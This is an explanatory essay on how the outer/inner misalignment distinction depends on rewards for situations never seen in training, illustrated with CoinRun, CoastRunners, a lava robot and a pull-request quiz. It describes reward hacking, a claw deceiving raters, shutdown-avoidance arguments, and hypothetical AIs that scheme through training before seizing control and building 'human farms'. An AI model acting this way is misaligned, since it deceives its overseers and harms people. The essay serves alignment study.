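# How the choice of training distribution decides whether an AI failure counts as outer or inner misalignment

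## Rewards, training distributions and the two kinds of misalignment

AI safety researchers use the terms outer misalignment and inner misalignment for failures in which an AI system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The failure is outer misalignment if the reward, the score that training pushes the system to raise, was wrong, and inner misalignment if the reward was right but the system learned some other goal. Designers can respond to outer misalignment by rewriting the reward, whereas inner misalignment may require more varied training or a different way of learning.

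The labels "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" become hard to apply when a system fails in a situation that never came up in training. The system received no reward there, so whether the reward was "right" about that situation depends on what one supposes it would have been and on which situations one thinks it had to cover. Both labels rest on a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for what it does.

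### How a reward trains a system

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The system observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The reward function, R(s, a), gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely, and the loop repeats.

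Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard aim, which is to choose the policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. For one run through situations s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the sum is R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …, and "expected" means averaged over the runs that could occur, each weighted by its probability. A policy therefore has no expected reward until someone has fixed which situations come up and how often. In a driving game where rain falls in one race out of a thousand, a policy that skids in the wet loses almost nothing on average. If rain falls in every second race, the same policy does badly under the same reward function.

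Learning uses only the numbers that the reward function R returned during training. A designer may have written R as a line of code that would return a number for any situation, but the function itself does not become part of the policy.

### What training covers

The training distribution is the set of situations used in training, together with how often each occurs. The visited situations are those on which the algorithm computed rewards and used them to update the policy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a training dataset in this strict way, as the inputs over which the algorithm calculates its losses and gradients (the quantities that drive each update). In many reinforcement learning algorithms, each input is a record of one step, containing a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation.

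The situations a policy sees in training can be a small part of what its environment can produce. A game may generate endless levels while training uses only some of them, and within each level the policy sees only the places it goes. The policy also influences where it goes, so every update changes what it sees next. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) singles out this shift in the training distribution as a reason to take generalization seriously.

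After training, the system is deployed, and the situations it meets in use, together with how often each occurs, make up the deployment distribution. For simplicity, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes that the system stops learning once it is deployed, and most discussions of the subject do the same. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those that come later.

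A difference between training and deployment can look trivial to a designer. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid game that gave a reward of +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no reward but protected against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. The researchers then let the agent play for 200 steps under the same rules and rewards. Late in a long episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even when no monsters were left.

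### The narrow and the wide sense of "inner"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined both terms more strictly than later writers have. The paper is about trained systems that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they internally search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective they explicitly represent. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything; a person designed it to do the job. A neural network might be like the bottle cap, or it might have learned to plan.

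If the network has learned to plan, both it and the algorithm that trains it are optimizers. The training algorithm selects among possible networks by a base objective, which in reinforcement learning is roughly the expected total reward. The network, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, selects among its own possible actions by a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed well, not something a programmer wrote. In their terms, outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

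They illustrate the second gap with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different rule, 1 for reaching something red, would have produced the same scores throughout training, and the two rules part company only in mazes with blue doors and stray red objects:

| Situation | Rule "reach a door" | Rule "reach something red" |
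|---|---|---|
| Red door, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door, in a new maze | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door, in a new maze | 0 | 1 |

An agent that heads for the red object can still navigate mazes, but it uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal. The general problem is underspecification, in which several goals fit the training rewards equally well.

Read strictly, the 2019 definition makes inner misalignment depend on how an agent works internally. Two agents could run to the same red object, one because it plans towards red things and the other because it follows a set of trained habits, and only the planner would have an inner alignment problem. Telling them apart requires looking inside the network, which is hard.

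Usage has since widened, and the wider sense is called goal misgeneralization. It occurs when a system that was rewarded correctly in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues state that this can happen without mesa-optimization and that their own experiments do not demonstrate any. Shah and colleagues also drop the requirement of explicit search. For them, a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents that task. They report that people often call misspecification "outer" and underspecification "inner", and they distinguish three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they actually build into the training signal, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the first and second, and inner misalignment is a mismatch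 between the second and third.

The wide sense is now the usual one. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) classifies the inner alignment problem under goal misgeneralization, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misalignment to a specification that is incorrect or underspecified. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws incorrect general lessons from its training data.

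The change lets researchers apply the label "inner misalignment" by watching what a system does, but the label no longer describes how the system works inside.

### The boat and the coin

Two video-game agents serve as the stock examples, and each fits its label about as well as anything does.

The boat comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a racing game that most people think is about finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it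 caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This failure can be explained without distribution shift. The agent learned to circle during training, in a lagoon it had visited many times, and the points it collected there were real. Researchers at DeepMind (2020) explain that a reward for hitting blocks along the way, meant to help the boat towards the finish, changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Rewards that come from human judgement can fail in the same way. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. The human supervisors rewarded it because it looked as if it was grasping the ball.

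The coin comes from Langosco and colleagues. CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. The researchers altered the training levels so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. It generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, dealing with the hazards as capably as ever. (The failure became much rarer when they scattered the coin in even a small share of the training levels.)

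"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training. Running to the wall would have earned the same rewards, so the researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was aiming for it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The researchers also examined the critic, the part of the network that learns to estimate how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So although only the coin was ever rewarded, the critic had learned to value the end of the level, and the part of the network that chose the actions had learned the slightly different wrong objective of going right.

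*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that seek their graders' approval, still uses the example in its first paragraph.

### Telling them apart by score

In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by how well the system scores on the reward function it was trained with. If the reward is misspecified, the system behaves in a way nobody intended but still scores highly. If a goal has misgeneralized, the system scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. The boat's failure is outer because it beat human players on points, while the CoinRun agent's is inner because it ran past the only thing in the level worth any points.

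The inner label needs evidence of competence as well as a low score, because an agent that falls into the first pit also scores low, and that is a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. The first is that the system is an agent with some goal, which gives the path a probability of p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η(R), summed over candidate reward functions R with prior weights η(R). The second is that the system is a device that follows a fixed rule, and a similar sum over possible rules gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization requires a low test reward and, on average over the system's paths, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

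They worked this out in full for a small grid world. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for a game like CoinRun the evidence of competence is mostly that observers can see the agent clear the obstacles. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task. An agent that ran purposefully to the right but could not reach the moved coin if it tried would fail this condition.

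Calling a failure inner misalignment requires a reward value for a situation that did not occur in training. An agent's behaviour shows whether it is competent, but scoring that behaviour requires the reward function. For the CoinRun agent, that means knowing what the function returns when the coin lies halfway along a level and the agent runs past it. Langosco and colleagues knew this because they had a working game that gives a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. But no such situation came up in the original training, so no reward from one shaped the policy.

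## Why one failure can carry both labels

Suppose CoinRun's code had contained an extra line that gave a reward of 10 for reaching the end of any level whose coin was somewhere else. No training level had such a coin, so the line would never have run during training, and the researchers would have ended up with the same agent. It would still have run past the coins in testing, but it would have received 10 for reaching the end, so its failure would have been outer by the score test.

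### Two designers and some lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognize those and bases the reward on its output. When the robot reaches lava, the classifier's output is meaningless because it was not trained on lava. The reward for crossing is therefore arbitrary, and the robot may drive in and destroy itself.

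A simplified version has only grass, lava and a target. Each step onto grass gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives +10. Designers A and B both want the robot to stay out of lava, and each writes a table of rewards. Designer B enters −100 for lava. Designer A means to do the same but forgets the minus sign and enters +100. No training level contains lava.

Both designers use the same learning algorithm and the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a program. Their networks therefore start identical and take the same first step on the same level. The two tables give the same reward for that step, so the first update is also identical. The same holds for every later step and update, so A and B finish training with the same policy.

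In use, the robot meets a field with lava across the short route. It has learned to head straight for the target, so it crosses three tiles of grass and two of lava instead of taking an eight-step detour over grass. The crossing scores −3 + 200 + 10 = 207 under A's table and −3 − 200 + 10 = −193 under B's. The detour would have scored −8 + 10 = 2 under both.

The two robots, their training and the lava are the same, but the failures get different labels under the score test. A's failure is outer, because the robot did something nobody wanted and scored very well. B's failure is inner, because the robot competently reached the target by a route that the reward function punishes. This assumes that a little tuning would get it to take the detour.

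The label can change without entries as extreme as these. If L is the lava entry, the crossing scores 7 + 2L, which beats the detour whenever L is above −2.5:

| Lava entry | Score for crossing | Score for detour | Label by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | 207 | 2 | Outer |
| 0 (the designer forgot lava) | 7 | 2 | Outer |
| −1 (same as grass) | 5 | 2 | Outer |
| −3 | 1 | 2 | Inner, but only just |
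| −100 | −193 | 2 | Inner |

In a similar experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In the mazes where it could reach the gem without passing through the line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent's job was to collect lines. But a rule that rewards lines and a rule that rewards anything yellow would have given the same rewards throughout training. When the designers wanted lines, the failure is inner if they wrote the rule for lines and outer if they wrote it for yellow things. If they wanted yellow things, going for the gem was not a failure.

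### The argument in three premises

The lava example rests on three premises:

1. The reward function shapes the policy only through the rewards it returns in visited situations.
2. Whether a failure counts as outer or inner depends on the reward for the situation in which the failure occurs.
3. Two reward functions can agree on every visited situation and still disagree on the situation in which the failure occurs.

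Two reward functions that agree on every situation reached in training can produce the same policy, and so the same failure. If they disagree about the situation where the policy fails, the failure gets a different label under each. The label therefore depends on a reward value that training never used, as well as on the policy, its training and what the designers wanted.

### How the reward reaches the policy

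Besides rewards, the design of the network shapes a policy, and so does the vast amount of text a language model is trained on before it receives any reward. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which language models read what people write about misaligned AIs, inferred that they were AIs themselves, and behaved badly as a result. The argument still holds, because designers A and B can start from the same network and the same text. It assumes only that the reward function can't affect the policy except through the rewards it returned in training.

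The reward function can also affect behaviour if the system consults it when it acts. The robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe plans its path by working out what each candidate path would score. Such a robot would head for the lava with A's table and go round it with B's. The lava entry causes the behaviour here, so blaming the reward is correct.

A language model might also learn about the reward by reading. If it came across A's table in a code repository, the +100 could affect what it does near lava even though it had never earned a reward there. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on detecting what fine-tuning has taught a model, examines a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models, the networks that supply rewards for training other systems, prefer. It believed, for example, that recipes score higher if they include chocolate,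 even when chocolate is inappropriate, and that Kotlin code scores lower if it uses nullable types. So models can hold specific beliefs about how graders score. If a robot acted on a true belief about its designer's table, A and B would no longer get the same policy. A false belief would not separate them in this way, because a robot that wrongly believed lava earned +100 would walk into it under B's table as well.

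Some agents receive their rewards as an input while they act, so rewards during deployment can influence what they do. Shah and colleagues tested one that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given at the start. In training it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that used a bad order. The agent followed that one too, despite repeated negative rewards, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could in principle have used those rewards to correct its behaviour, but its learned policy didn't respond to them.

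If the system keeps learning in use, new rewards do shape the policy. A crossing would make A's robot more likely to enter lava again and B's robot less likely. Shah and colleagues observed such a correction in a game where an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left. As the agent became good at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. Lava may also prevent recovery, since B's robot can learn from the −100 only if it survives the crossing.

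### An entry with no effect

The lava entry has no effect on what a robot does once it has stopped learning, if it has no access to the table. Some alignment researchers conclude that it makes no sense to sort the failure by that entry. Their objection is that the entry played no part in producing the policy, so it can't explain what the policy does, even though Designer A can look up the reward for lava.

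Suppose designer A is told that the failure is outer misalignment, finds the missing minus sign, corrects it and retrains with the same seed. Because the training levels contain no lava, this produces the same robot, which crosses the lava again. The correction matters only if A also adds lava to the training levels, and designer B needs those levels just as much.

Still, only A made a mistake. If someone later adds lava to training without checking the tables, A's robot will learn to seek it out. So the label can identify a real error in the reward function even when that error had no effect, but it shouldn't be taken as an explanation of why the robot drove into the lava.

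### Reading a reward in its context

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, so they don't take entries like this literally. They interpret the function in the context of the environment the designer had in mind. A good designer picks a function that leads to good behaviour in that environment, but it may lead to any behaviour elsewhere.

They put this in terms of probability. Let φ be a list of how many tiles of each terrain a route covers, and w a list of what each terrain is worth, so that the route's reward is w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. The designer's true weights are w\*, and w̃ is what the designer wrote down. The model is then

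P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average tile count when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. A designer is more likely to write down w̃ if the behaviour it produces in training is good by w\*.

Every route in a lava-free environment has a lava count of zero. The true lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out of both the formula and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A robot that infers its designer's wishes from the table learns nothing about lava, whether the table contains +100 or −100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of the weights that remained plausible, and it went round the lava. It did less well when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target. A robot this cautious would also avoid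 an unfamiliar pot of gold.

On this reading, the tables of A and B carry the same information about what their designers wanted. Neither table counts as a statement about lava, so we no longer have a basis for saying that the reward was wrong about lava in A's case and right in B's.

### Where the label gets its reward value

The second premise fits the usual definitions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralization partly by a low score in the new situation, as Langosco and colleagues do. In its definition, an agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective U on the training distributions but, on new distributions, is optimal for some other objective Ũ and scores very badly on U. The agent can score badly on U in the lava field only if U has a value there.

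*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) includes the same requirement as an assumption. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in one corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". The paper assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, but acknowledges that in practice a reward function may be misspecified in just such cases. If it rewarded the mouse for going to the empty corner, the failure that the paper calls goal misgeneralization would score highly and count as outer misalignment.

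One way to reject the premise is to judge only the rewards the robot received during training. Those rewards were all correct under both tables, so both failures count as inner misalignment and the conflict disappears. But by that standard, a designer can enter +100 for lava without making an error in the reward.

### What training leaves open

If training misses any situation, changing the reward there leaves every training reward the same. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the term "training-compatible goal set" for the range of goals that training leaves open. The set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each state visited during training is the best one available. For CoinRun, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Shuffling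 the rewards of unvisited states never removes a function from the set.

If the robot's policy is optimal in training, A's and B's tables both belong to this set. So does a function that treats lava like grass, which fits the robot's behaviour in the lava field better than B's table does. The failure is labelled outer if the designers wrote one of the functions that favour crossing, and inner if they wrote one that forbids it but the policy behaves as if it had learned a different one.

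The set of goals compatible with training is wider than it may seem, because the goals only have to favour the same behaviour, not assign the same rewards. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues point out that the rewards the agent received were enough to rule out "shields are worth collecting for their own sake". But an agent with that goal would still have done well in the short training episodes, so training did not correct the goal.

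Krakovna and Kramar use the set to predict behaviour. If shutting down is the best choice under some goal in a new situation, they can make a second goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could return to repeatedly. The swap changes nothing in training, so the second goal is also in the set, but under it the agent does better by staying on. If n states allow such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is patient and cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. To predict what trained agents will do, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal from the set at random. Training probably doesn't pick so evenly in real networks, given how consistently the CoinRun agents settled on going right.

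Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. They prove that if training in such an environment could produce any agent that is optimal for U there, and Ũ diverges sharply from U elsewhere, then training may produce an agent that optimizes Ũ in new situations. They do not show how often this happens. If the developers had trained on Ũ instead, they could have got the same agent. It would have been faithful to its reward, so any behavior they disliked would have been the fault of Ũ.

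The lava doesn't have to be absent from training either. Suppose total scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average. If a fraction α of the levels contain lava, a policy that gets only those levels wrong loses at most α on average, so training can stop there when α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result of this form for proxy goals in general. With a little lava in training, A and B could still get the same robot, though they would no longer be certain to.

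### Two ways a goal can be unidentifiable

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the answer may not be unique. Representational unidentifiability means that the possible reward functions differ only in their units. If A doubled every entry in the table, the crossing would score 414 and the detour 4, and no robot would have reason to behave differently. Experimental unidentifiability means that the observer hasn't seen the agent in enough environments to tell apart two goals that really are different.

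In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too and lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding, because the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can build any environment can determine the reward function as closely as desired, apart from its units, using a small number of environments that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

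Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to experimental unidentifiability, meaning that the agent meets situations that separate its goal from the intended one only after training. Watching the robot in a few more lava fields would help show what it pursues, by making it clear that it treats lava as ordinary ground. It wouldn't settle whether the failure is outer or inner misalignment, because that also depends on what the designers' table contains.

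Researchers disagree about whether underspecification belongs under outer or inner misalignment. Shah and colleagues associate it with inner misalignment, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it a common cause of goal misspecification, which the paper equates with outer misalignment. The paper adds that both problems can occur together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it. Robot A arguably fits that description, since the table was wrong about lava and the policy never learned about lava from the table.

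### Failures that keep one label

Some failures are still unambiguous. The points the CoastRunners boat earned in its lagoon helped shape its policy. Any reward function that agrees with the game's in the situations the boat visited during training also rewards circling, so the failure is outer under all of them. Changing the reward for circling would also have changed what the boat learned.

Other failures keep their label under the modest assumption that the same event earns the same reward wherever it happens. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had picked up many keys in training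 without reward. To call this failure outer, one would need a reward function that starts rewarding keys once they become plentiful. Such a function would fit the training rewards, but nobody would write it by accident. It is much more ordinary to mistake a plus sign for a minus or to get an arbitrary reading from a terrain classifier.

Some labels also imply a claim about training that could be false. In *steve2152 s shortform*, the forum user steve2152 considers describing a model's lying and cheating as generalization from training that rewarded cheating. That description suggests that the model would not be cheating now if it had never had the chance to cheat successfully in training. Whether this is true does not depend on what the reward would have been in a situation that training never reached.

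CoinRun falls somewhere in between. The reward for a misplaced coin had no more effect on the original agent than the lava entry had on the robot. But anyone can check that reward by running the game's code, which isn't possible when the reward comes from people's judgement.

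## What the reward would have been in situations never seen

When people supply the rewards, rewards exist only for the cases they rated. The reward a system would have received in a situation that never came up in training is a counterfactual reward, and determining it requires deciding what would have happened. How hard that is depends on what "the reward function" means.

### Three meanings of "the reward function"

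The term can refer to a program. An AI that learns chess the way AlphaZero did gets +1 for checkmate, −1 if its opponent checkmates it and 0 for a draw, and part of its source code computes this number from the board. The code can do this for any position, including ones that never came up in training, so the score test always has a value to use, even if it is a bad one.

The term can also refer to the record of rewards issued in training, which lists each situation, the action taken and the reward given. Only these rewards shaped the policy. The record has no entries for situations that training never reached, so it can't be used to score a failure there without being extended, and infinitely many extensions are consistent with the existing entries.

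In its third sense, the reward function is whatever the evaluators would have said if asked. Some alignment researchers think this is often easy to find out, because designers can go back to the same evaluators with new cases. That works for ordinary cases, such as a question that didn't reach the evaluators last month but can be sent to them now.

Asking what the reward would have been works less well when the answer depends on how one imagines the raters being asked. They might have ten seconds or a whole day. They might see only the system's answer, or also everything the system did to produce it. If the system has bribed or frightened them, one has to choose between the rating they would give now and the one they would have given before. These choices can lead to different rewards.

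A reward computed by a program seems more determinate than one given by human raters because everyone agrees on how to find out what it would have been. In CoinRun, for example, the answer is whatever the code returns with the coin in the new position. But if a system overwrites the memory where its score is stored, the number the learning algorithm receives differs from the number the code should have produced, and someone has to decide which one is the reward. This kind of choice comes up much sooner with human raters.

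One philosophical account of the alignment problem centers on a much older difficulty about following rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person who has always said "plus" meant addition. The person's past sums also fit a function Kripke called "quus", which matches addition for every number the person has tried and gives five for anything larger. Kripke argued that no fact about the person's history or mind settles which function they meant. A record of rewards also fits many rules that differ on new cases. But the alignment difficulty doesn't depend on Kripke's more sweeping doubt, because even when a programmer knows exactly what "useful code" means, it may be unclear which button they would press under threat.

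### The pull-request quiz

In 2023 Rohin Shah, first author on the DeepMind paper on goal misgeneralization, described giving a quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. They had to classify each of two scenarios as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. Both scenarios involved an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that other programmers review and merge if they accept them.

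In Scenario 1, people tell the AI in conversation what they want, and it writes a pull request. If programmers judge the pull request useful, they merge it and the AI receives a reward. Their judgments are correct throughout training. After deployment, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements (lines that make a program display text).

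In Scenario 2, the training is the same and the programmers again judge correctly, but the AI noticed during training that it was being trained. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it was helpful.

A majority of the researchers called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost all of them called Scenario 2 inner misalignment.

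Those answers are inconsistent, because Scenario 2 is just Scenario 1 with more information about what the AI was thinking. Someone who is sure that Scenario 2 is inner misalignment should answer "inner" or "ambiguous" for Scenario 1, because its description leaves open whether the AI was scheming.

The answers can be defended with probabilities. Let p be the chance that an AI that behaves as in Scenario 1 was also scheming as in Scenario 2. If all the scheming cases are inner, the chance that Scenario 1 is outer is at most 1 − p. Someone who puts p at 0.01 can be up to 99 percent confident in "outer", but someone who puts it at 0.4 can be at most 60 percent confident. One reader of the quiz said they had reasoned roughly like this. Shah doubted that many others had, because most researchers would probably find Scenario 2 fairly likely after hearing Scenario 1.

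Shah's other guesses concern how the stories are told. Scenario 1 describes only the training process, which may suggest "outer", while Scenario 2 describes the AI's thinking, which may suggest "inner". This fits the answers well, but it isn't a usable way to sort failures, because most involve both a training process that produced a bad system and a system whose thinking then led to harm. Some researchers may also treat deception as the mark of inner misalignment, although an AI with bad goals can have reason to deceive people no matter where those goals came from.

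The quiz recorded the first reactions of a small group, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, though discussing it doesn't show which label is correct.

### Two readings of the design objective

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is what they build into training, and the revealed objective is what the system's behaviour shows.

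In the quiz, the ideal objective is to write useful code for people who want it. The revealed objective is to get people to merge pull requests, by force if necessary. The design objective could be either of these:

- how well the pull request implements the feature, as a programmer evaluates it
- how likely a programmer is to merge the pull request

The two design objectives, quality and the probability of merging, gave the same rewards throughout training, because the programmers merged a pull request exactly when it was useful. On a human farm, a useless print statement scores badly on quality and very well on the probability of merging. The failure is inner if the design objective was quality, because the designers built in what they wanted and the AI learned something else. It is outer if the design objective was the probability of merging, because the AI did what the designers had built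 in.

More facts about the case wouldn't settle what the reward would have been in situations never seen. The designers gave some programmers a button and connected it to the reward, but never wrote a formula for quality or for the probability of merging. The reward function can be read as the judgement programmers make in normal circumstances, the only ones training sampled. It can also be read as the physical process of people looking at the AI's work and clicking, whatever state they are in. One researcher who discussed the quiz preferred the physical reading and concluded that both scenarios were mainly failures to specify the reward.

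In 2022, Shah and colleagues presented a similar story as a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Their AI learns from programmers' comparisons of pull requests, hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click "merge". In their account, the intended goal is to implement the requested features, and the misgeneralized goal is to get clicks. That label is correct if the reward function measures how well the features work, but if it rewards clicks, the bribes earn reward and the failure is outer misalignment.

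### The shoplifting answer

The same problem arises in a real language model, without any takeover. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave practical advice, such as choosing a part of the store that staff watch less closely. GPT-3, an OpenAI model without this fine-tuning, responded to the same prompt with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT was competent at answering questions, but it answered one that its designers wanted it to refuse.

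Shah and colleagues present this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. On harmless questions, a model that always answers informatively behaves the same as one that does so unless the question is harmful. The model could therefore have learned the wrong goal from correct ratings. That would make the failure inner, provided that the people who rated the answers would have given the shoplifting advice a low rating.

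It isn't clear that the labellers would have preferred a refusal. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, and a labeller who followed that instruction might well have preferred detailed advice. In that case the reward favoured behaviour that the designers didn't want, so the failure counts as outer misalignment.

Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's authors, who guessed that the actual ratings were probably noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. They conclude in a footnote that the label is still unclear.

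Part of this question is about what happened in training. If the training data included enough questions like this one, somebody with access to the ratings could count how many favoured the advice. But a count might not give a satisfying answer. Suppose 100 labellers had each compared the advice with a refusal. The ratings would have favoured the harmful response if 55 labellers preferred it, but not if 45 did. It would be odd for ten votes to change what kind of failure this was, especially if the model gave the same answer either way.

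If no such questions came up in training, we have to imagine how the labellers would have rated the answers, which depends partly on their instructions. They might have rated the advice differently if OpenAI had told them to put harmlessness first. So a counterfactual reward can be unclear even when ordinary people are rating a familiar sort of question and nobody has tampered with their judgement.

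### Judging only the feedback the system received

One proposal classifies failures using only the feedback on the actual training data, so it doesn't depend on what the reward would have been in unseen situations. If that feedback was bad, the failure is outer misalignment. If it was good but the system generalized poorly and behaved badly, the failure is inner misalignment.

Under this test, it doesn't matter what a programmer on a human farm would click. The feedback in both quiz scenarios was correct, so both failures count as inner misalignment. The test is also useful in practice because an outer label points to feedback the system actually received. Correcting that feedback can change the system, unlike correcting the lava entry.

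The test needs a boundary between training and what comes afterwards. One critic asked about a superintelligence that gets good feedback, meets no distribution shift and still causes a catastrophe during training. The reply was to count everything before it starts to carry out its plan as training data. Shah and colleagues had a tree-chopping agent that never stops learning, and they similarly counted all its experience up to a given step as training data. This keeps the test usable, but the label can depend on where the analyst puts the cut-off, because a later one adds more feedback to the training data.

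A larger difficulty is deciding what makes feedback good. If good feedback only has to reward good outputs and not bad ones, the programmers in the quiz gave good feedback in both scenarios. A stricter standard would reward a good output only when the system chose it for the right reasons. By that standard, the feedback in Scenario 2 was bad, because the programmers rewarded useful pull requests that the AI had written to deceive them, so the failure is outer. Scenario 1 becomes ambiguous, since nobody has said why the AI wrote useful code.

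| How the failure gets its label | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, if the design objective is quality | Inner | Inner |
| Score, if the design objective is the probability of merging | Outer | Outer |
| Feedback, judged by outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback, judged by outputs and reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Most common answer in the quiz | Outer | Inner |

No test reproduces both of the researchers' answers. The scenario that almost everyone called inner misalignment becomes outer misalignment when the standard for feedback includes reasons, even though the AI and its training are the same.

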